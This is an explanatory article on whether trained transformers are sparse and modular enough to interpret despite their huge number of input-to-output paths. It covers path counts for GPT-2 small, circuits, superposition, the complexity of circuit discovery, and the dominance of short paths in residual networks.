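# Are trained neural networks sparse and modular enough to be explained despite their huge number of paths?

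## What a path through a transformer is and how many there are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers that define its calculations. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, but nobody specifies what any particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out, from the weights and internal calculations, the steps that lead to the network's answer.

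One obstacle to explaining a transformer is the number of paths from its input to its output. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard test case, has about 95 million billion paths by one common way of counting. If an explanation had to cover each path separately, even this small, old model would be impossible to explain.

### The parts of a transformer

For each token, the transformer holds a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed entry from a lookup table. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "residual stream" for this running sum. The stream itself does no processing, so every component has access to whatever all the earlier ones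 added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits.

The components that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token up to and including the current one. How well the query matches each key determines the proportion the head takes from that position, and these proportions are its attention pattern. The head then computes a value vector at each position, averages these vectors using the proportions as weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current token's stream. MLP layers work on one token at a time. They multiply the token's vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix to return to the size of the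 stream. The intermediate numbers are the neurons, and each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them.

Neurons would be convenient units of explanation if each one stood for something, but Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding neurons that did. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the model's activations that are each meant to stand for one concept. They usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active entries in a long list. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) used a list of 12,288 features for the 768-number stream of GPT-2 small. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if the model uses that many features, they must overlap. Storing more features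 than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes small interference between the features.

The architecture alone gives some reason to expect it. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a 50-layer transformer, the first 25 layers together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The last 25 contain as many again, and the two groups are connected only through the stream.

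### The path expansion

Elhage and colleagues began with a simplified transformer that has attention heads and no MLP layers, and they set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each component. Suppose there is one layer of twelve heads. Run the model on a prompt, record the attention patterns, and hold them fixed. Each head is then a linear operation, which means that its output for a sum of vectors is the sum of its outputs for each vector. Write E for the embedding, U for the unembedding and H₁ to H₁₂ for the heads. The whole model is a product, and multiplying out the brackets turns it into a sum:

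U(1 + H₁ + … + H₁₂)E = UE + UH₁E + … + UH₁₂E

The 1 stands for the residual stream, which carries the vector past the layer unchanged. The sum has thirteen terms, each a path from input to output. UE is the direct path. It involves no other token, so it can contribute only statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other twelve terms runs through one head and describes how an earlier token that the head attends to raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

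With a second layer, whose heads are G₁ to G₁₂, there is one more bracket to multiply out:

U(1 + ΣGⱼ)(1 + ΣHᵢ)E = UE + ΣUHᵢE + ΣUGⱼE + ΣΣUGⱼHᵢE

That gives 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues call the last 144 terms "virtual attention heads". In each one, a second-layer head reads the output of a first-layer head and moves it on. The virtual head's attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. For example, if both heads copy from the previous token, the virtual head copies from two tokens back, although no actual head in the model does so.

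Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had already described the same structure while studying a different question, in *Attention is not all you need* (2021). They showed that a network with L attention layers of H heads each has C(L, l) × Hˡ paths that pass through exactly l heads, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l of the L layers. Summing over all values of l gives (H + 1)ᴸ paths. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads therefore has 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion.

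Holding the attention patterns fixed ignores their dependence on earlier heads. A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, just as it computes its values. Elhage and colleagues distinguish V-composition, which produces the virtual heads, from Q-composition and K-composition, in which an earlier head changes where a later one attends. An attention score compares two residual stream vectors. After the first layer, each vector is a sum of thirteen parts, so the score of a single second-layer head expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms.

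Leaving out these terms would omit the best-known mechanism in small transformers, the induction head. For example, a text might contain "Nathan", split into the tokens "N" and "athan", and later another "N". A first-layer head adds information about the previous token to each token's stream. A second-layer head uses its query at the new "N" to find the token that followed the earlier "N". It attends to that token, "athan", and raises its score as the next token. The first head affects the second through the second head's keys, and the sum over virtual heads does not include this connection.

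### The count for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one MLP. In each layer, a path goes through one of the heads or bypasses them all (13 options), then goes through the MLP or bypasses it (2 options). This gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, paths through the whole model. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, a 2026 paper on pathways in vision and language models, describes the same pattern without separating the heads. It writes a linearised layer with attention A and MLP M as (1 + M)(1 + A), which expands into a bypass term, an attention-only term, an MLP-only term and a mixed term.

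A path can enter a head through its query, key or value, so it makes sense to count these entrances separately. Each layer then has (1 + 36) × 2 = 74 options, and the total rises to 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²².

All these paths lie in a much smaller graph, whose nodes are the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers, the input and the output. An edge is a direct influence of one node on a later one. Because everything passes through the shared stream, each node has an edge to every component in later layers, and each head also has one to the MLP layer in its own layer. Elimadi gives a total of 32,491 edges. Of these, 31,320 run into the queries, keys and values of heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output.

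The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the depth, while each added layer multiplies the number of paths. Doubling GPT-2 small from 12 to 24 layers would give it 134,245 edges, about four times as many, and 7 × 10⁴⁴ paths.

Both numbers depend on what one takes as a node. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small at four levels of detail.

| Nodes | Options per layer | Paths | Edges |
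| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole attention layers and MLP layers | 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 325 |
| Heads and MLP layers | 26 | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 11,611 |
| The same, with query, key and value inputs separate | 74 | 2.7 × 10²² | 32,491 |
| The same, with every neuron as a node | 113,701 | 4.7 × 10⁶⁰ | 633 million |

The model is the same in every row, so a path count means little unless the choice of nodes is stated with it. Counting each token position separately raises the numbers again. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) treat a head at the third token and the same head at the seventh as different nodes, on the grounds that different positions often need different computations. For a text of ten tokens, GPT-2 small then has 10 × 32,491 = 324,910 edges, not counting the edges by which heads carry information between positions. The number of paths also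 grows with the length of the text. For example, a route that enters two heads by their values and ends at the tenth token can pass through 55 combinations of positions.

The algebra above does not give an exact sum over paths once the model includes MLP layers, because a nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the function's values. For example, (2 + 3)² is 25, but 2² + 3² is 13. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear residual network with L blocks is exactly a sum of 2ᴸ paths. A nonlinear one can also be expanded into 2ᴸ path terms, but these generally leave a nonzero remainder.

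Paths are still well defined. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives each path its own copy of the input. A network with two blocks f₀ and f₁ has four paths, so it becomes f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀, and an experimenter can change one copy of x while leaving the other three alone. The copies x₂ and x₃ still meet inside f₁, so the effect of changing one can depend on the other. The path count of a real transformer is therefore the number of separate routes by which the input can influence the output, but the effects of those routes aren't all independent and can't simply be added up to get the output.

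### Circuits and ablation

Researchers usually pick one behaviour and look for its circuit, the subset of nodes and edges that carries it out, rather than try to explain a whole model at once. One such behaviour is completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) represents an earlier team's circuit for this task as 262 edges. The circuit put 72 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, compared with 84 for the full model.

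The usual test is ablation, which means switching a node off by setting its output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average value (mean ablation). A related method substitutes the node's value from a different prompt. If the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is off, the circuit is called faithful. Finding the smallest such circuit is hard, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes an exact search as intractable. With 32,491 edges there are 2³²⁴⁹¹ subsets, so working with edges rather than paths does not avoid exponentials entirely.

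### Three ways a trained network could be simpler

The path counts above depend only on the architecture, so a GPT-2 small with random weights has exactly as many paths as the trained model. It is an open question whether training leaves a network much simpler than its path count suggests. Three properties could make it simpler.

Sparsity means only a small share of the possible connections or units has any real effect. Modularity means the nodes fall into groups, or modules, with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. Low rank means the matrix connecting two parts transmits few independent directions for its size.

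Authors use "sparse" and "modular" in several senses. Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero, activation sparsity is the share of units that are inactive on a given input, and circuit sparsity is how small a part of the network a faithful circuit needs. Some authors also call a group of nodes a module when certain tasks use it and others do not, regardless of its links. Under superposition, features that overlap slightly will nearly always have some small link between them, so researchers have to decide how weak a link must be before they ignore it.

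The three properties would help in different ways. If only one head per layer of GPT-2 small mattered, along with the MLP layers, the 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths would shrink to 4¹², about 17 million. If instead the heads and MLP neurons of every layer split into four equal groups with no links between groups, each group could be studied on its own. Counting each group's share of an MLP layer as one node, there would be 4 × 8¹² paths in total, about 275 billion. Low rank would not change the number of paths, but it would reduce what travels along them, perhaps from 768 numbers to a handful. Attention heads have such a limit built in. A head in GPT-2 small works with vectors of 64 numbers, so it can pass on at most 64 independent directions.

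A connection matrix can be sparse, low-rank or modular without being either of the others, as three examples with 768 rows and 768 columns show. If every entry is 1, the matrix has rank one but no zeros and no groups. If each row has ten nonzero entries in random positions, almost 99 percent of the matrix is zero, but its rank is close to the maximum and it has no clear groups. If the matrix has two equal, dense blocks of random numbers and zeros everywhere else, it is perfectly modular, but half of its entries are nonzero and it has full rank.

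Measurements on real models also have to distinguish sparsity from modularity. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested all 28,512 possible links between heads in different layers of GPT-2, counting query, key and value links separately, and 1,051 of them (3.7 percent) passed its statistical threshold. The same number of links placed at random would be just as sparse, so the paper needed a second analysis to test whether the links formed groups. That analysis sorted the heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers.

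## When a large number of paths makes a network hard to explain

If the effects of a network's paths simply add up, we can find their combined effect without listing them. So the number of paths in GPT-2 small, 9.5 × 10¹⁶, doesn't by itself make the model hard to explain.

### Adding up the paths of a linear network

Take a network with an input x, two intermediate nodes a and b, and an output y. Each node after the input is a weighted sum of earlier ones:

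a = 2x
b = x + 3a
y = 5x − 4a + 2b

Four paths lead from x to y. The strength of a path is the product of the weights on its edges:

- the direct path: 5
- through a: 2 × (−4) = −8
- through b: 1 × 2 = 2
- through a and then b: 2 × 3 × 2 = 12

The strengths add up to 11, so raising x by 1 raises y by 11. Working through the three equations in order gives the same answer. If x is 1, then a is 2, b is 1 + 6 = 7, and y is 5 − 8 + 14 = 11. This calculation uses each edge once, so the number of steps depends on the number of edges, not the number of paths.

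The general method puts the weights in a matrix A, with a column for each source and a row for each target.

| | from x | from a | from b | from y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| to x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to a | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to b | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| to y | 5 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying A by itself gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes. From x to y that is −8 + 2 = −6. A³ does the same for three-edge paths and has 12 in that position. A⁴ is zero, because no path here has four edges. The influence over all paths is the sum of these powers, and there is a formula for it:

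A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula holds because (I − A)(I + A + A² + A³) multiplies out to I − A⁴, which equals I. One matrix inversion therefore gives the combined influence between every pair of nodes, however many paths join them. If every weight is set to 1, the formula counts paths, and the entry from x to y becomes 4. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make all the weights positive and then use the formula to rank nodes in graphs of a language model's computation.

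If GPT-2 small were linear, computing the total would take 11,611 steps, one for each edge. Each step would involve vectors and matrices instead of single numbers, but there would be no need to handle the 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths separately. In the example, a reader can't tell from the total of 11 that one path contributes 12 and another subtracts 8, but can still work this out from the three equations, which describe the network completely.

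### Paths that interact

This method fails for nonlinear units. A common one, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose two signals u and v, each either 0 or 1, reach a unit that outputs ReLU(u + v − 1). The unit outputs 1 only when both signals are 1, so it computes their logical AND. Neither path has any effect alone, so assigning each a strength and adding the two cannot give the correct output.

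To learn what such paths do, a researcher may have to test them in combination. Two paths have four on-off combinations, and twenty have about a million. In the worst case, the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of paths, which itself grows exponentially with depth.

One way around this is to study a single prompt and hold the nonlinear parts fixed. On a given prompt, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the network behaves like a linear one whose matrix A depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues similarly make effects add up by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation, and replacing the MLP layers with a trained substitute whose features affect one another linearly.

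The resulting matrix describes only that prompt. A network with 100 ReLUs could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, each with a different matrix. How hard the network is to explain depends on how many of these patterns occur in practice and how much they have in common, and counting paths doesn't measure either of these.

### What sparsity and modules do to the count

Suppose each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small survives with probability p, independently of the others. There are then an average of (1 + 12p)(1 + p) ways through each layer, and multiplying the averages for the twelve layers gives the average number of paths through the model. The table compares GPT-2 small with a model that has twice as many layers.

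| Components kept | Average options per layer | Expected paths, 12 layers | Expected paths, 24 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 26 | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 9.1 × 10³³ |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 × 1.1 = 2.42 | about 40,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1.12 × 1.01 = 1.13 | about 4 | 19 |

Removing 90% of components cuts the number of paths by a factor of more than two trillion. But the number still grows exponentially with depth, because sparsity reduces the base, not the exponent. A 45-layer model with only a tenth of its components left would have more paths than the full GPT-2 small. Removing edges instead leaves fewer paths, because every path has one more edge than components. If each edge survives with probability 0.1, about 4,000 paths remain in the 12-layer model.

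The number of paths stops growing if a fixed number of components, rather than a fixed share, survives as models get deeper. K components can form at most 2ᴷ paths, because a path is a choice of which components to pass through. The number of paths also depends on how the components are arranged. The twelve heads of a single layer form only 13 paths, counting the bypass, while twelve successive MLP layers form 4,096. Random removal is therefore only a rough guide to a trained network, whose important components might well follow one another across layers.

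Modules also reduce the base. If the heads in each layer split into four groups of three, with no links between groups, the number of paths through heads alone falls from 23 trillion (13¹²) to 67 million (4 × 4¹²), a factor of about 350,000.

However, the groups have to be closed, with no links between them. Only about three in a million of the original paths stay inside one group, so even weak links between groups restore a huge number of paths. If links within a group have a strength of 1, links between groups have a strength of 0.1, and all effects have the same sign, then paths that cross between groups carry 89 percent of the total strength. If the links between groups have a strength of 0.01, those paths still carry 21 percent. In a real network, many of these effects would have opposite signs and cancel, but a researcher can't assume that links have little combined effect just because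 each one is weak.

### Why weak links may be everywhere

Superposition is a reason to expect weak links throughout a network. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream typically overlap by 1/√768, or 3.6 percent. Suppose the stream holds 12,288 features in random directions. If all of them were active at equal strength, their overlaps with any one feature would add up to noise about four times as strong as that feature's own signal. If only 50 were active, the noise would be about a quarter of the signal. So superposition works only if few features are active at a time.

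Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that a network can also compute with features in this state. Their main task is to compute the AND of every pair of m on-off inputs, of which only a few are on at once. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and the obvious design uses one ReLU for each, as in the example above. Their design instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and makes it respond when at least two of them are on. Averaging all the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair gives an estimate of that pair's AND. Other inputs sometimes activate some of these neurons, but averaging keeps the error small.

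This design needs roughly m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compared with about m²/2 for one neuron per pair. But it computes each pair using many neurons that also help compute many other pairs, so a researcher can't divide the network into a separate small circuit for each pair.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on how far this sharing can go. To compute m′ output features, a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. The basic argument is that the weights must contain enough information to specify the outputs. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and each output is the AND of an arbitrary pair of inputs. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 19 bits, and specifying all 1,000 takes about 19,000 bits. If the network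 is made too sparse to hold that much information, it loses some of what it computes. The proof also covers networks that make some errors.

These papers show what networks could do, but training might produce something else. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the pairs task, usually with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. Hänni and colleagues' design has mostly zero weights, but the trained networks were completely dense, with every neuron contributing to every output. The trained networks didn't form separate circuits even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. Adler and Shavit, however, report that later work found one of the techniques from their constructions in small networks after ordinary training. This technique sends inputs through channels set aside for particular outputs.

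Newgas's dense network is still easy to explain. In a typical solution, each neuron gives about three-quarters of the inputs a weight of 0.1 and the rest a weight of −0.25. For any pair of inputs, this sorts the neurons into four classes. Class A gives the positive weight to both inputs, class B only to the first, class C only to the second, and class D to neither. With a constant of 0.05 added to each neuron's input, and ignoring noise from the other inputs, the outputs are as follows.

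| Inputs that are on | A | B | C | D | 4 × (A − B − C + D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. This network is neither sparse nor modular, and it has 495 million paths from an input through a neuron to one of the 4,950 outputs. One small table still explains how it works, because every output follows the same rule. The 1,000 arbitrary pairs in the counting argument have no common rule, so a complete explanation would have to list them.

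It's unclear how far these results carry over to language models. Hänni and colleagues assume in their theory that features are either on or off and that few are on at once, but they consider it an open question whether a significant share of real features are sparse. Meaningless links do turn up in practice, though. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the weights between features in an 18-layer language model and found large ones even between features that are never active together, which can't affect the model's behaviour on ordinary text. They removed many of these links by taking into account how often two features are active together, but this works badly when one feature keeps another switched off.

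### Small errors that add up

An explanation that leaves out all the weak links makes a small error at each step, and these errors may grow as they pass through the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a very simple transformer. It has one attention head and no MLP layer, so a signal can only go through the head or bypass it. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies, which were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. They also worked out the mechanism, in which the head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

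They then used this understanding to prove that the model reaches a certain accuracy. Such a proof has to cover the parts that the explanation leaves out, so they assumed that these parts lower accuracy as much as possible. The table shows four of their 102 types of proof.

| Type of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
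| Split the model into its parts and check each one | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the parts work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use the cheapest approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The explanation is accurate. For example, it treats the matrix that determines attention between tokens as having rank one. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix transmits a particular direction. This matrix's largest singular value is about 7,800, and the next is about 13. But the matrix is a product of four others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each one separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

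This problem gets worse with depth. If each of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers multiplied the signal by a factor up to 10 percent too high, the final error could reach 1.1²⁴ − 1, or 885 percent. If the errors were random and independent, with a typical size of 10 percent, the final error would typically be about 52 percent.

For most purposes the typical error matters more than the worst possible one, and Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case. Networks may also correct their own errors. Hänni and colleagues showed that errors in their design could grow exponentially from layer to layer, but that extra layers between the steps can prevent this by cleaning up the signal. They also cite earlier experiments on GPT-2 small in which slightly changing the activations barely changed the output, though they consider this only weak evidence that the model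 corrects errors.

Errors in actual explanations seem to accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in a language model and in the simplified version they used to explain it. One layer later, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The differences grew considerably over the following layers. So errors may build up in a simplified description of a model even if they stay limited in the model itself.

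### The search for a circuit

Even if a small, accurate circuit exists, someone has to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for networks made only of MLP layers in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. In the basic version, given a network, one input and a maximum size, the task is to find a circuit within that size that still gives the network's output on that input when all other neurons are set to zero.

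They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A method that solved every case in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably even harder.

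Looking only for small circuits doesn't solve this. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so there are about 10³⁹ ways to choose ten of them. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this kind of search remains hard even for shallow networks and small circuits. They also showed that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. The difficulty comes mainly from the number of possible sets of neurons rather than the number of paths, since shallow networks have far fewer paths than deep ones.

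These results are about the worst case. Proofs of this kind typically build a network whose weights encode a problem already known to be hard. They show that no fast method works for every network, but networks trained on text may be very different from the ones in the proofs. Many problems that are hard in the worst case are manageable in practice. For example, satisfiability asks whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. It is also NP-complete, yet existing programs solve many large cases. Adolfi and colleagues note that the single-input circuit problem can be translated into satisfiability, so these programs might help.

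Researchers can also look for a circuit that need not be the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that gives the right output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Researchers can find one by removing neurons one by one until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is quasi-minimal, and the last neuron removed is the essential one. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron, but the circuit may include many neurons it doesn't need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents search algorithms with provable guarantees.

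Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes ideal circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They point out that current methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. We would expect such circuits if the problem were hard in practice, but crude search methods would also produce them.

### Whether a short explanation exists

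In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise the more basic objection that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact through countless weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start with large-scale patterns. They doubt that anyone could condense the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If this were possible, they argue, a much smaller model could probably do the same job.

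They are almost certainly right that no paragraph could fully explain a large language model. The 1,000 arbitrary pairs above take more than two kilobytes to list, and a language model has learned far more than 1,000 unrelated facts. But a long explanation isn't necessarily difficult. People can easily use a long dictionary because they look up one entry at a time. An explanation of a model could work the same way if the model's behaviours were separate enough to study one by one.

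A network with a short explanation can't always be replaced by a smaller one. Newgas's network has about ten million weights and a very short explanation, but it already uses only about a fifth of the neurons that the one-per-pair design needs. The comparison with the weather is also limited, because researchers can record every number in a neural network, repeat a calculation exactly and change any part of it. Meteorologists can't measure every molecule or run the same day twice.

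*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a stronger objection, that faithful explanations must become more complex as systems do, until they are useless. None of the results above shows that this must happen. Still, some supporters of interpretability have given up on complete explanations. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that understanding AI systems down to the neuron is "neither likely nor desirable" and defends less complete kinds of understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it could test on practical safety problems. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass strict tests.

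Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer. They argue that compressing a model loses the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that the risks often lie in those cases. Gross and colleagues found a similar trade-off even in a transformer with a single head. Their shorter proofs guaranteed less, although the model was right on almost every input. Researchers can look for exceptions by testing an explanation on deliberately difficult inputs, but they can't test every input except in very small models.

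## How long the paths that carry the signal are

The shortest path through GPT-2 small skips every component, and the longest pass through all 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers. The average path passes through 17 of these 24 layers. If long paths carried almost no signal, an explanation could ignore nearly all of the 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied the lengths of the paths that carry the signal in image classifiers. They used residual networks, in which each module adds its output to a running sum, as the layers of a transformer do. Their main network had 110 layers, grouped into 54 modules. A path can go through or skip each module, so there are 2⁵⁴ paths (about 1.8 × 10¹⁶). The number of modules a path goes through follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 54 coin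 tosses. The average is 27, and more than 95 percent of paths go through 19 to 35 modules.

### Deleting modules and measuring gradients

Veit and colleagues first deleted single modules from the trained network. Each deletion removes half of all paths, but most deletions had no noticeable effect on accuracy. In an older type of network without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Deleting ten modules from the residual network left one path in 1,024 and raised the error rate from about 6 percent to around 20 percent. Swapping modules at random also raised the error gradually. Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined and that don't depend strongly on one another.

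They then measured how much each path length contributes to training. Training adjusts weights using the gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if a given number changed slightly. The researchers ran images forward through the whole network, then sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen modules and around all the others, so it followed a single path of length k. They did this 1,000 times for each length and found that the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with k. They then multiplied the typical gradient per path by the number of paths of that length.

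A simple example shows why short paths contribute most of the gradient. If every module passes on a quarter of the gradient, a path of 11 modules carries 4¹⁶, or 4.3 billion, times as much gradient as a path of 27. There are about 20,000 times as many paths of 27 modules, but the shorter paths still contribute about 200,000 times as much in total. Under this assumption, 97 percent of the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 modules, or 10 to 34 layers. Veit and colleagues found the same range in the real network.

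These paths make up only 0.45 percent of the total, but that is still about 80 trillion paths. As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a network using a random 23 of the 54 modules at each step, which kept the paths short. Its error rate was 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Multiplying the gradient per path by the number of paths assumes the gradients all point the same way. If their directions were random, they would partly cancel, and in the example above the largest contribution would come from paths of about 3 modules instead of 11.

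A path's gradient also differs from its contribution to the answer. If a path adds 5 to the output whenever the input is positive, its gradient is zero for those inputs, but removing it changes the output by 5. If a path computes 100x, its gradient is 100, but it contributes nothing when x is zero. The experiment therefore shows which paths guide training, but the trained network may rely on other paths to produce its answers.

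### Short paths in attention-only transformers

Dong and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect short paths to matter most in transformers. Each head on a path averages vectors from different tokens, so the tokens become harder to tell apart as the path gets longer. For attention layers without skip connections or MLPs, they proved that the differences between tokens can shrink to roughly their cube at each layer, provided the weights are small enough. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 would become 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. Skip connections prevent this by providing shorter paths.

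They also measured how much paths of different lengths contribute to answers. They trained six-layer transformers with two or three heads per layer on three small tasks: memorising random labels, sorting letters, and finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. They then randomly sampled paths of a given length and used only the sum of their outputs to answer. Paths through one head were more than 80, 60 and 65 percent accurate on the three tasks, respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing.

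However, this way of measuring length ignores how earlier heads influence where later ones attend. An induction head would be on a path of length one, even though it can't work without a head in an earlier layer. A path counted as short can therefore depend on a long chain of computation.

### How the strength of each module changes the answer

In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) expand a residual network into a sum of terms, grouped by how many modules each term involves. They multiply each module's output by a factor λ before adding it to the residual stream, so a term that involves k modules is multiplied by λᵏ, which shrinks it when λ is below 1. The number of terms grows exponentially with depth, and they argue that this is why very deep networks have needed normalisation to keep their outputs from exploding.

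The table shows this for a network with 100 modules, assuming that all modules are equally strong before scaling and that all effects have the same sign.

| λ | Average path length, weighted by strength | Share of strength in paths of at most 3 modules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | about 10⁻²³ percent |
| 0.1 (1 divided by the square root of the depth) | 9 | 1.6 percent |
| 0.01 (1 divided by the depth) | 1 | 98 percent |

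Short paths dominate only in the last row, but Dherin and Munn found that networks were more accurate with λ near the value in the middle row. If the effects had random signs, their squares would add up instead, and the middle row would have the values that the last row has now. Whether short paths dominate therefore depends on how strong the modules are and how much their effects cancel, and both have to be measured in the trained network.

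### What short paths would save in GPT-2 small

The number of paths through exactly k components of GPT-2 small is the coefficient of xᵏ in (1 + 12x)¹²(1 + x)¹². At each of the 12 attention layers, a path goes through one of 12 heads or skips the layer, which gives a factor of 1 + 12x. At each of the 12 MLP layers, it goes through the MLP or skips it, which gives a factor of 1 + x.

| Most components on a path | Paths |
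| --- | --- |
| 1 | 157 |
| 2 | 11,455 |
| 3 | 515,387 |
| 4 | 16 million |
| 6 | 6.3 billion |
| No limit | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Only one path in 185 billion passes through at most three components. A person who spent a minute on each of these paths would need about a year without breaks, and a computer could easily test them all. Their number also grows much more slowly with depth than the total number of paths. A model with 24 layers would have 4.6 million of them, about nine times as many. But dividing the network into finer nodes cancels much of this reduction. If every neuron is a node and the query, key and value inputs are separate, there are 6.7 trillion paths through at most three components.

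The limit is useful only if the excluded paths carry little in total. Even if the average long path were a billion times weaker than the average short one, the long paths together would outweigh the short ones by 185 to 1 if all effects had the same sign.

Individual short paths may also contribute very little to a model's prediction, even when they are easy to read. Chen and colleagues used their expansion to read three-word patterns from paths through single heads in the first layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. One head promoted phrases like "into account", and another promoted mathematical notation. When the researchers removed four such heads one at a time, the logits of the matching words fell by between 0.0001 and 0.157. Even the largest drop lowers a word's odds by only about 15 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components partly duplicate what these heads do,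 and they had also followed only some of the paths through each head.

### Skipping layers in language models

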